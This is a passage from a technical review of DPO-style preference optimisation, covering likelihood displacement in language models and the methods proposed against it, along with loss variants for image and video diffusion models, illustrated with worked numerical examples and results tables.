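|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.30 |
| KL penalty (DPO) | 6.3% | under 0.01% | 93.7% | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| Combined penalty (χPO) | 72.4% | 0.2% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.36 |

DPO loses nine tenths of the original quality, while χPO improves on it slightly. Comparing them at the same β favours χPO, since a larger β would also protect DPO. At β = 0.5, the KL penalty gives an average of 0.33. Huang and colleagues prove that as the dataset grows and the rare answers become correspondingly rarer, χPO with a well-chosen β comes steadily closer to the quality of always giving the safe answer, and no β lets DPO keep up. More generally, how much data χPO needs depends on how well the comparisons cover one good way of answering, whereas DPO needs them to cover every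 way the model might answer.

Caution gives worse results when the reward is right. If the learned reward had ranked the two rare answers correctly, the KL penalty would have given an average of 0.97 at β = 0.1, and χPO only 0.62. The guarantee also assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and that the network can represent the ideal solution. The best β depends on quantities that a developer does not know in advance.

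### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues bring back the separate reward model but not reinforcement learning. They train a reward model on the preference pairs, use it to score the answers in the dataset once, and then train the generator so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amounts. For two answers y₁ and y₂ the loss is

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β [ log( π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − log( π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x) ) ] )²

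This gives training a finite target. If the reward model scores two answers 0.5 apart and β is 0.1, their log-ratios must differ by 5. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 meet the target and bring the loss to zero. Under DPO, the same log-ratios leave a loss of 0.474, and training continues to widen the gap.

Values of −1 and −6 also differ by 5, so the loss still allows both answers to lose probability to others outside the data. The proof that distillation leads to the ideal generator assumes that the pairs cover all possible answers, which no real dataset does. A more cautious version therefore adds the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one. This term becomes large if the trained model almost stops producing answers that the reference model gives often. This version can also use a set of reward models, in which case it theoretically maximises the improvement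 over the reference model under the least favourable of them.

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit summaries with a planted length bias. They relabelled pairs of summaries using a reward model as the true judge, then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. Distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data, particularly in its cautious form.

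That is good evidence of resistance to a bias in the labels, though the test gave one variant an advantage. Its five reward models were trained on subsets of the data in which the longer summary won at different rates, so they varied in the same way that the researchers had manipulated the data. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the data can't build a set of reward models that varies in the relevant way.

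## Language models that make the preferred answer less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the first worked example, the log-ratios were +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 give the same margin and loss, but the preferred answer is then about 150 times less likely than before training.

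Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each start with a probability of 1%. With log-ratios of +2 and −3, the preferred answer rises to 7.4%, and all answers outside the pair fall from 98% to 92.6%. With log-ratios of −5 and −10, the pair together has less than 0.01%, and nearly all the probability is on answers that nobody compared. The loss does not depend on how good those answers are.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, defining it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the preference loss improves. Several teams had already noticed it, and researchers are still working on it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both answers to zero. Xu, Kai and colleagues (2025) address displacement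 in diffusion models in *Beyond Reward Margin*.

Any probability taken from the winner and loser goes to other answers. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the winner, for example because they paraphrase it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Training on one word

Researchers had blamed displacement on long answers, large numbers of training pairs, limited model capacity, or the imitation training that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen without these complications. Each of their prompts contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it. The answers were pairs of single words, such as "No" (preferred) and "Never" (rejected). After imitation training on the preferred words, they trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on a single prompt.

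The preferred word always lost probability at some point in training, by between 21 and 96 percentage points. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Training on pairs with opposite meanings did less harm. Llama-3-8B trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" almost stopped writing "Yes" in that exact form but switched to variants with different capitals or spacing. The results were similar without the imitation training, and with the IPO loss instead of the DPO loss.

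Training a language model to prefer "No" to "Never" can lead it to answer "Yes" because of how it picks words. The model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and holds another vector for each word in its vocabulary. It scores a word by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results, and then converts the scores into probabilities. DPO on a one-word pair pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Every other word's score rises or falls according to how well its vector lines up with that difference.

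This example uses an invented vocabulary of three words, each represented by two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how mild. "Never" is (2, 0), "No" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), or less negative and milder. The dot product of this difference is −2 with "Never", 0 with "No" and 2 with "Yes", so "Yes" lies further than "No" in the direction from "Never" to "No". The table shows the probabilities as the hidden vector moves one and then two units along the difference, with the word vectors held fixed and β = 0.1.

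| | No (winner) | Never (loser) | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.693 |
| After one unit | 70.5% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.598 |
| After two units | 24.8% | 0.03% | 75.2% | 0.513 |

The loss improves throughout because "Never" loses probability faster than "No" does. Real training also changes the word vectors, which have thousands of numbers each. Razin and colleagues prove that the winner still loses more probability when its word vector resembles the loser's, and that the words that gain probability are still those whose vectors line up with the difference between the two.

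### A score for similar answers

For longer answers, the effect of a small training step depends on two gradients. An answer's gradient is the direction in which changing the model's weights raises that answer's log-probability fastest. Write g_w for the winner's gradient and g_l for the loser's. DPO moves the weights along g_w − g_l, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

winner: g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l

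loser: g_w · g_l − g_l · g_l

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive an equivalent result for the probabilities themselves. The shared term g_w · g_l measures how much adjusting one answer affects the other. If it is larger than g_w · g_w, pushing down the rejected answer's probability lowers the preferred answer's probability by more than the direct push raises it.

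For example, in a model with only two weights, let g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (1.2, 0.9). Then g_w · g_w is 1, g_w · g_l is 1.2 and g_l · g_l is 2.25. In units of the step size, the winner falls by 0.2 and the loser by 1.05. The gap between them grows by 0.85, so the loss decreases.

Computing gradients for every pair in a large dataset would be slow. Razin and colleagues developed a quicker measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. It adds up the model's hidden vectors over all the positions in each answer. With S_w for the winner's total and S_l for the loser's,

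CHES = S_w · S_l − S_w · S_w

The score has the same form as the expression above for the change in the preferred answer's likelihood, but with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a large fall. Calculating it takes one pass of the model over the data. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector freely, and it replaces a set of varying coefficients, most of them positive in practice, with 1.

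These are considerable simplifications, so the experiment matters more than the proof. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by CHES. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO separately on each group. In every model tested, the preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher CHES scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers gained probability. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the similarity of the final hidden vectors alone.

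Pairs of similar answers are easy to find in real data. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points to a question in UltraFeedback whose preferred and rejected answers are both "Female." In another pair, the answers differ mainly in whether they call Dan "the protagonist" when he takes a drink from the cooler. Plain CHES also partly measures length. Hidden vectors from different answers nearly always have positive dot products, so a longer rejected answer tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version when they filtered data.

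### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals

They tried this filter when training two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred to non-refusals. When both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one.

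Both models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts the preferred and rejected answers were both refusals. Training on these pairs resembles training on "No" and "Never", and it had a similar result. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% on the training prompts and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on prompts kept out of training. Refusing was the only aim, so these falls did not come from the trade-off between refusals and helpfulness that is common in safety training.

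Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals both had high CHES scores, and training on either kind alone was enough to lower the refusal rate. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the decline returned. Keeping all the pairs and adding an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answers also prevented the decline, but raised refusals less than filtering did. A different set of comparisons, drawn from varied models and labelled by people, caused no displacement.

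Filtering this strictly discards at least 85% of the data, which matters if the pairs were expensive to collect. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the difficult pairs with a method called MixDPO. It applies DPO to pairs with clearly different quality ratings, then trains the model to imitate the winner in pairs whose ratings are less than half a point apart. On UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs fell into the second group. MixDPO improved on DPO across three chat benchmarks with AI judges. However, a small gap in ratings isn't the same as a high CHES score, because a refusal and a compliant answer might earn similar ratings and still have very different hidden vectors.

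### How much harm displacement does

DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign there. For an open-ended request, many answers are about as good as the one in the dataset, so it may not matter if training makes some of them more likely and that one less likely. They leave open whether filtering by CHES would help with general instructions.

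The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. It suggests this happens because only a few responses are correct, so any probability a correct answer loses is likely to go to a wrong one.

Jian and colleagues argue that the lost probability goes mainly to whatever answer the model already considers most likely. They sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 from a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used five correct answers as winners and five incorrect ones as losers, and left the model's most likely answer out of both groups. DPO made the winners more likely and the losers less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. Their theorem supports the claim less strongly than the experiment does, because its proof assumes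 that every answer other than the winner, the loser and the most likely one has almost no probability, so the lost probability can only go to the most likely answer.

Still, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-410M, where probability became concentrated on outputs that were already likely, while the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely. The word-vector example helps explain this. A rise in score multiplies a word's existing weight, so the same rise adds more probability to a likely word than to an unlikely one. The answers that gain probability therefore depend on both how well they line up with the training direction and how likely they were to begin with. Displacement does more harm to a model with a common wrong answer than to one whose likely answers are mostly right.

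### DPO-Positive

Filtering leaves the loss unchanged. Other repairs alter it so that the winner's own probability counts, as well as its lead over the loser. Arka Pal and colleagues introduced one of the earliest, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug* (2024). Write R_w and R_l for the two log-ratios. The loss is

−log σ( β [ R_w − R_l − λ · max(0, −R_w) ] )

The extra term is zero as long as the winner is at least as likely as under the reference model. If the winner becomes less likely than that, the term reduces the margin by an amount that grows with the drop. With β = 0.1, DPO gives a loss of 0.474 both for log-ratios of +2 (winner) and −3 (loser) and for log-ratios of −5 and −10. Adding the term with λ = 5 leaves the first loss unchanged, but in the second case the quantity inside σ becomes 0.1 × (5 − 25) = −2 and the loss rises to 2.13.

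Penalising drops in the preferred answer's likelihood can make the model learn less from the comparison between answers. Once the penalty applies, the preferred answer's log-ratio counts 1 + λ times as much as the rejected answer's, so training comes closer to plain imitation of the preferred answers. The comparisons are worth learning from, at least for general chat. Pang and colleagues report that on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate rose from 3.7% before preference training to 9.4% after DPO. A penalty that brings training too close to imitation could lose part of that gain.

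### DPO-Shift

Yang and colleagues make a gentler change. They multiply the loser's term by a factor f between 0 and 1:

−log σ( β R_w − f · β R_l )

Training then pushes the loser's probability down less, which reduces the side effect on a similar winner. The two-weight example shows the drawback. With the same gradients as before, the first training step changes the log-probabilities as follows.

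| | Winner | Loser | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1.05 | −0.26 | −1.16 | +0.90 |
| f = 1 (DPO) | −0.20 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| f = 0.95 | −0.14 | −0.94 | +0.80 |
| f = 0.75 | +0.10 | −0.49 | +0.59 |
| f = 0.5 | +0.40 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

A smaller f makes the preferred answer more likely but widens the gap between it and the rejected answer less. At f = 0.5, the rejected answer also becomes more likely. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever the two gradients are similar enough, as they were for most pairs in UltraFeedback. They also tried f = 1.05 with Llama 3-8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

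On held-out data, a smaller f left the preferred answers more likely, but it also made the model order fewer pairs correctly. With f = 0.95, Llama 3-8B's perplexity on the preferred answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after ordinary DPO. A lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. This result confirms that the method reduces displacement, but it is not independent evidence of better answers, because the method is designed to raise the probability of the preferred answers.

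The evidence on quality is mixed. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scored out of 10, Llama 3-8B got 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. With f = 0.95 it got 6.44, so differences of about 0.2 may be noise. For Qwen 2-7B, none of the ten fixed values of f beat DPO's 6.88, though raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 during training gave 7.04. Values near 1 probably do little harm, while low values probably discard too much of the information in the comparisons.

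### Bilevel preference optimisation

Jian and colleagues also use imitation training, but they nest it inside preference training instead of finishing it first. They divide the model's weights into the main network, φ, and a small set of added weights, θ. The inner problem is to find the φ that best imitates the preferred answers for a given θ. The outer problem is to minimise the DPO loss subject to φ solving the inner problem. This nested form is called bilevel optimisation.

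Solving the inner problem completely at every step would take far too long, so the method turns it into a penalty:

L_DPO + λ ( L_imitation(θ, φ) − L*_imitation(θ) ) + γ · L_gradient

L*_imitation is the lowest imitation loss that any φ could reach with the current θ. The algorithm estimates it by copying φ and training the copy briefly, for a single step in the main experiments. The penalty is small when the main network imitates the preferred answers about as well as it can, and grows if training widens the margin by moving the network away from them. The last term penalises a gradient for the rejected answer that is longer than the gradient for the preferred one, because a small step is certain to make the preferred answer more likely when its gradient is longer.

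The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where displacement should matter. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | Original model | Imitation only | Imitation, then DPO | Bilevel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.3% | 44.3% | 35.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 5.1% | 50.5% | 49.6% | 54.4% |

For the Qwen model, ordinary DPO erased all the gains from imitation training. The bilevel method also beat DPO on UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter model. Its win rate was 55.3%, compared with 50.5% for DPO, under one AI judge, and 51.0% compared with 48.1% under another.

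However, the GSM8K comparison does not isolate the effect of the bilevel structure, because the new method also kept training on correct solutions during the preference stage and used a learning rate about three times DPO's. A fairer comparison is with DPO plus a simple imitation term in the loss. Adding that term improved results modestly on GSM8K but not consistently on UltraFeedback, and the bilevel method did better on both. The bilevel method needs extra computation for the inner training step and a suitable λ. A small λ gives results close to DPO's, and too large a λ slightly lowers accuracy. The gradient term made little difference.

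### Identifiers written from general to specific

All these methods apply the preference loss to whole answers. In some outputs, one early choice decides most of the result, and training on the rest of the answer can interfere with learning that choice. A clear example is a recommender system in which a language model writes an item's identifier. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) describes identifiers made of three codes, each from a set of 256, in which items with similar content share their first codes. The model predicts a user's next item by writing these codes in order, from general to specific.

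A wrong first code leads to the wrong part of the catalogue, and later codes cannot correct it. The search also keeps only a limited number of partial identifiers at each step, so it may discard the right item early. *TAAL* (Sun, 2026) found that 91.9% to 96.6% of retrieval failures on three public datasets happened in the first two steps. *Aligning Where It Matters* (Li, 2026) found that pretrained language models also have most of their advantage over other recommenders in the early codes.

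DPO gives the early codes no priority. An identifier's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its codes, so the margin between two items is also a sum, and any codes the items share at the start cancel out. The first code at which the items differ is the critical decision, and Li argues that later codes interfere with learning it in two ways.

A pair's total margin can be positive even when training has made the critical decision worse. Suppose the difference between the log-ratios is −2 at the critical code but +4 and +3 at the two later codes. The total is 5, which at β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. DPO treats the pair as fairly well ordered, so it weakens its updates. The critical code alone has a margin of −0.2 and a loss of 0.798, which would produce an update almost 50% stronger.

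The other concerns the direction of the update, because all the codes depend on the same weights and a change that improves the later codes can damage the critical one. If the gradient of the critical margin is (1, 0) and the later codes contribute (−1.5, 1), DPO moves the weights along the sum, (−0.5, 1). This lowers the critical margin by 0.5 per unit of step size while raising the total margin.

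Li's method, Critical-Branch DPO, applies the loss only at the first code where the two identifiers differ. In the example, training then follows (1, 0) and the critical margin rises by 1. Li can guarantee that the critical margin will improve because a small enough step along a quantity's own gradient always increases it. The later codes get no preference training from that pair, so the model relies on what it learned about them before.

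The guarantee covers the difference between two codes, not the probability of the preferred one. Both codes could still lose probability to the other 254, just as "No" and "Never" both lost probability to "Yes". Critical-Branch DPO therefore removes the interference from later codes, but likelihood displacement could still occur at the critical code.

Li tested the method on KuaiRec and KuaiRand-1K, two datasets from the short-video app Kuaishou, and found it effective for recommenders with and without a pretrained language model. The result without one fits the argument that the interference comes from writing an identifier code by code and does not depend on pretraining.

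## Image generators that lose realism under DPO

In 2023, Bram Wallace and colleagues used Diffusion-DPO to train two openly available image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5) and its larger successor SDXL. Diffusion-DPO replaces the log-probabilities in DPO with denoising errors. They trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, a public dataset of people's choices between two images for the same prompt. According to *ToPO* (2026), about 12% of the dataset's comparisons are ties, and removing them leaves 851,293 preference pairs for 58,960 prompts.

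Fu and colleagues compared the tuned models with the originals using five automatic scorers, and the weaker generator, SD 1.5, gained more than SDXL. Three of the scorers, PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward, predict which image people would prefer, and the other two rate an image's looks and its fit with the prompt. On average, they rated the tuned SD 1.5 above the original on 66.8% of prompts, but the tuned SDXL above its original on only 54.3%. Two of the five slightly favoured the original SDXL. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) mentions that PickScore's developers trained it on an earlier version of Pick-a-Pic, so its scores are not fully independent evidence.

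Training on the winners alone, with the ordinary denoising loss, gave a more extreme version of the same pattern. In Fu and colleagues' tests, it beat Diffusion-DPO on all five scores for SD 1.5 but left SDXL worse than the original model on all five. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports a similar contrast and attributes it partly to the source of the images, which came from generators much better than SD 1.5 but worse than the final SDXL. Whether imitating the winners helps therefore depends on whether they are better than what the model already produces.

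### Errors that rise on winners and losers alike

In November 2025, Fu and colleagues examined how denoising errors change during Diffusion-DPO training. On SD 1.5, the gap between the errors on preferred and rejected images widened as intended, but only because the error on rejected images rose faster. The network also got worse at reconstructing the images people preferred. Its own images gradually became oversaturated and distorted. With longer training, PickScore and HPS v2 rose at first and then levelled off or fell.

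This is the image version of displacement in language models, and the explanation is similar. A step that raises the error on the loser changes weights that the winner also depends on. Fu and colleagues calculate how strong the push against the loser can be before it harms the winner. Let L_w and L_l be the denoising errors on the winner and loser, and let g_w and g_l be their gradients. Training follows the simplified loss

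L_w − λ·L_l

where λ is the strength of the push against the loser. At λ = 1, this gives the same direction as Diffusion-DPO. A step of size η changes the weights by −η(g_w − λ·g_l), so to first order the winner's error changes by

−η( g_w · g_w − λ · g_w · g_l )

If g_w · g_l is zero or negative, pushing against the loser cannot raise the winner's error. If it is positive, the winner's error stays level or falls only when

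λ ≤ ( g_w · g_w ) / ( g_w · g_l )

In the two-weight example from the language models, where g_w was (1, 0) and g_l was (1.2, 0.9), the limit on λ is 1/1.2 = 0.83. At that limit, the winner's error does not change and the loser's rises by 0.675 per unit of step size, so the gap still grows, but more slowly than the 0.85 at λ = 1. DPO-Shift also weakens the loser's term, but it uses the same factor for every pair, while this rule sets a separate limit for each pair.

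Computing full gradients for each pair is slow, so the method, Diffusion-SDPO, uses a shortcut. It compares only the errors in the network's output, which training has to compute anyway. With e_w and e_l for the predicted noise minus the actual noise on the winner and the loser, the rule is

λ = (1 − μ) · ( e_w · e_w ) / ( e_w · e_l )

with λ capped at 1. The number μ, between 0 and 1, is a safety margin to allow for the inaccuracy of the shortcut. On SD 1.5, the shortcut gave almost the same PickScore as full gradients (0.2174 against 0.2176) and added one second to a training step of about three minutes, where full gradients added over two minutes.

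The guarantee holds only for exact gradients and very small steps, and only for one pair at a time. In the main experiments, each step averaged over 2,048 pairs, so an update that is safe for one winner could still raise the error on another. Fu and colleagues' evidence that the rule works is mainly empirical. When they used it, the winner's error fell early in training and stayed low.

### What the safeguard gains

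Adding the safeguard raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate against the original model from 66.8% to 77.3% on SD 1.5, and from 54.3% to 57.6% on SDXL. Fu and colleagues also added it to two related methods. On SD 1.5, it helped DMPO, the method proposed in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), about as much as it helped Diffusion-DPO. It made little difference to DSPO on the same model, because DSPO already gives the winner more weight as training proceeds.

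Fu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, a flow model with 12 billion parameters, on their own set of 186,000 preference pairs. GenEval tests whether an image contains the objects named in the prompt.

| | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO | −0.78 | 0.23 |
| Diffusion-DPO, learning rate 100 times lower | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 1.11 | 0.71 |

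Plain Diffusion-DPO ruined the model at the normal learning rate and barely changed it at the lower one. The safeguard made the normal rate usable. But Fu and colleagues report no results for learning rates between those two, so plain Diffusion-DPO might have achieved some of the same improvement at an intermediate rate.

The safeguard can leave the losers with little influence on training. On FLUX.1-dev, λ was typically about 0.1, so the push against the loser had a tenth of its usual strength and training was close to imitating the winners. For SD 1.5, imitation alone did about as well as the safeguarded method, scoring higher on two of the five measures and lower on three. SDXL gives better evidence that comparisons are worth keeping. Imitation made that model worse on every measure, while Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard improved it on every measure, though only slightly on looks. All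 these scores are automatic, and Fu and colleagues did not ask people to compare the images.

Since the loss depends only on the gap, both errors can also fall. In *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, Wu, Huang and colleagues tuned SD 1.5 with D3PO, a related method that applies DPO to individual denoising steps. The rejected samples became steadily more likely under each of three reward signals. A safeguard for the winner alone would not prevent this drift, because the winner is improving too. The paper's remedy mirrors DPO-Positive by adding a penalty when the loser becomes more likely than under the reference model. It improved five of six scores on prompts about animals, but the models had trained on the same kinds of scores, so the improvement may partly be a better fit to the proxy.

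### Pairs that are too close or too easy

In November 2025, Xu and colleagues published *Beyond Reward Margin*, their analysis of displacement in diffusion models, which they tested on video generators. They worked out how a single training step on one pair changes the probability of any other sample o at a given noise level. To first order, the change in log p(o) is proportional to

β(1 − a) · G(o) · [ K(o, w)·G(w) − K(o, l)·G(l) ]

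Here G measures how far a sample lies from the network's prediction, and K measures how similarly two samples depend on the network's weights. The factor a is σ(margin), so 1 − a shrinks as the model ranks the pair more confidently. When o is the winner, the winner and loser have the same opposing effects as before.

Xu and colleagues find problems at both small and large margins. When the margin is small, training steps change the probabilities of the winner and loser by nearly the same amount, so lowering the loser's probability tends to lower the winner's too. This happens just when DPO's updates are strong. When the margin is large, the updates become weak. The factor 1 − a falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so training almost stops making the winner more likely. They call this suboptimal maximisation.

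They treat both as forms of likelihood displacement, but only the first fits the usual definition, which requires the winner's probability to fall and not just stop rising. The second may not be a fault, since the model may have little left to learn from a pair it already orders correctly. The fading is also part of DPO's design, and Rafailov and colleagues found that language models could degenerate without it.

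Their method, Policy-Guided DPO, has a correction for each problem. Let r_w and r_l be the log-ratios of the winner and loser between the trained and reference models. The loss is

−γ · log σ( β·r_w − α·β·r_l ) − (1 − γ) · r_w

The weight α reduces the push against the loser, which is meant to protect the winner when the two are close. The weight γ moves the loss from comparing the pair to simply making the winner more likely, which is meant to keep training going when the margin is large. Both depend on the margin relative to the loser's log-ratio:

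α = σ( K₁ · (r_w − r_l)/r_l ) and γ = σ( −K₂ · (r_w − r_l)/r_l )

with a tiny constant added to r_l to avoid division by zero.

These formulas do not quite match their description. At a margin of zero both weights are 0.5, although Xu and colleagues say that γ is close to 1 at small margins. They set K₁ and K₂ to 10, and with equal constants γ is always 1 − α. The loser's term is multiplied by both weights, so it never has more than a quarter of its weight in ordinary DPO. The formulas also divide by r_l, so they work in reverse when r_l is negative, which happens whenever training has made the loser less likely. The sample code in the paper also replaces the last term of the loss with the squared difference between the trained and reference models' predictions on the winner. That would keep the two models' predictions close together instead of making the winner more likely. The experiments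 are therefore better evidence for the general approach of weakening the push against the loser and adding a separate term for the winner than for these schedules.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on Wanx2.1, which animates a starting image, and VideoCrafter2, which generates video from text. For each prompt they generated four videos, scored them with VideoAlign, the video reward model from Liu and colleagues, and paired the highest-scoring video as winner with the lowest-scoring as loser, which gave 3,000 pairs. VideoDPO in the table is an earlier application of DPO to video. The first three scores in the table come from VideoAlign and the last from HPS v2.

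| | Visual quality | Motion quality | Fit with prompt | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanx2.1, original | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.238 |
| Winners only | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.231 |
| VideoDPO | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.233 |
| Policy-Guided DPO | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.255 |
| VideoCrafter2, original | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.206 |
| Winners only | −0.81 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.214 |
| VideoDPO | −0.03 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.233 |
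| Policy-Guided DPO | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.249 |

The training pairs were also chosen using VideoAlign, so the first three columns mainly show that the method is better at raising the score it was trained to raise. Policy-Guided DPO also has the best HPS v2 score on both models, and 30 people who watched 18 videos from each method preferred its results for visual quality, motion, fit with the prompt and overall. Training on the winners alone badly damaged VideoCrafter2's visual and motion quality, so comparing winners with losers clearly helped that model.

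The new method also reduced the displacement. VideoDPO lowered the probability of both winners and losers on VideoCrafter2, while the new method raised the probability of the winners. Xu and colleagues also compared the two losses step by step and found that theirs left the winner with a higher probability in 81.7% of steps on Wanx2.1 and 76.9% on VideoCrafter2.

On Wanx2.1, each correction helped by itself. Weakening the training signal against the losing sample raised motion quality from VideoDPO's 0.86 to 1.02, nearly all of the full method's gain. The separate term for the winning sample accounted for most of the improvement in visual quality and prompt alignment.

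### Leaving the pretrained region

A rising error on the winner is a warning sign, but it doesn't show much about which images the generator will produce instead. Han and colleagues addressed this in August 2026 with their account of manifold drift. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise. The tiny fraction that look realistic lie close to a much thinner set, which mathematicians model as a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all arrangements. A pretrained generator has learned an approximation of this surface.

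Let M₀ be the set of outputs that the reference model can produce. A tuned model shows manifold drift if it can produce outputs outside M₀. The ideal solution to the DPO objective cannot produce such outputs, but training a flow model adjusts the velocities that carry noise to an image, and nothing in that adjustment forces the final image to stay in M₀.

Han and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for leaving it. Fix the starting noise x₁ and let F(θ, x₁) be the image that a model with weights θ makes from it. One training step changes the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ − α∇L, where L is any loss and α is the step size. For a small step, the image moves by about −α · DF[∇L], where DF converts a change in the weights into a change in the image. This movement can have a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. Writing Π for the perpendicular part, the condition is

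Π( DF[∇L] ) ≠ 0

If it holds, the new image lies off the surface for every sufficiently small step.

The proof depends on how little a surface curves over short distances. On a circle with a radius of 1, a point that moves 0.01 along the circle ends up only about 0.00005 away from the tangent at its starting point. This deviation shrinks with the square of the distance. A perpendicular movement proportional to the step size shrinks more slowly, so for a small enough step, the surface's curvature cannot account for it.

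The theorem applies to any loss, including plain imitation, and it does not measure how far the image moves. Almost any update to a large network will have some perpendicular part, and if that part is tiny, its effect on the image would be invisible. The theorem explains how drift can happen, but the case against Flow-DPO in particular depends on a separate argument about the loser's error.

Without its outer function and the constant reference errors, Flow-DPO minimises the velocity error on the winner minus the velocity error on the loser. The first part alone would be harmless, since the best it can do is fit the winners. The second part has no best value, because an error can grow without limit. Suppose the network receives an image so noisy that it cannot tell whether it came from the winner or the loser, and suppose the correct velocity is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. If the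 network predicts v, the difference between the errors is

(v − 1)² − (v + 1)² = −4v

This keeps falling as v rises past 1, so training pushes the prediction beyond the winner and away from both images. The outer function −log σ weakens the push as the margin grows but never reverses it. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that a diffusion model's prediction determines the movement at each step of generation, so enlarging the error on losers redirects the whole path. The loss rewards moving away from the loser but doesn't require the new path to end at a realistic image.

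### ThermoDPO

Han and colleagues' remedy, ThermoDPO, keeps the comparison but adds the winner's own error to the loss. Let ℓ_w be the trained network's velocity error on the winner, and let Δ_w and Δ_l be, as before, the trained network's errors minus the reference network's. For one pair at noise level t, the loss is

t² · τ · log( 1 + exp( (Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ ) + exp( ℓ_w/τ ) )

The number τ is called the temperature, after the physics formula that inspired the method. Without the last exponential, and ignoring the factors in front, this is the Flow-DPO loss with strength 1/τ. In ThermoDPO, the exponential adds a term to that loss that is never negative. This term is the anchor, and it grows with the error on the winner.

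The earlier Diffusion-DPO example shows its effect. In that example, errors of 0.18 on the winner and 0.23 on the loser gave the same loss as errors of 0.25 and 0.30. With τ = 0.1 and the factor t² left out, the Flow-DPO part is also the same in both cases, at 0.047. But the full loss is 0.204 in the first case and 0.262 in the second, so training now favours the network that still reconstructs the winner well.

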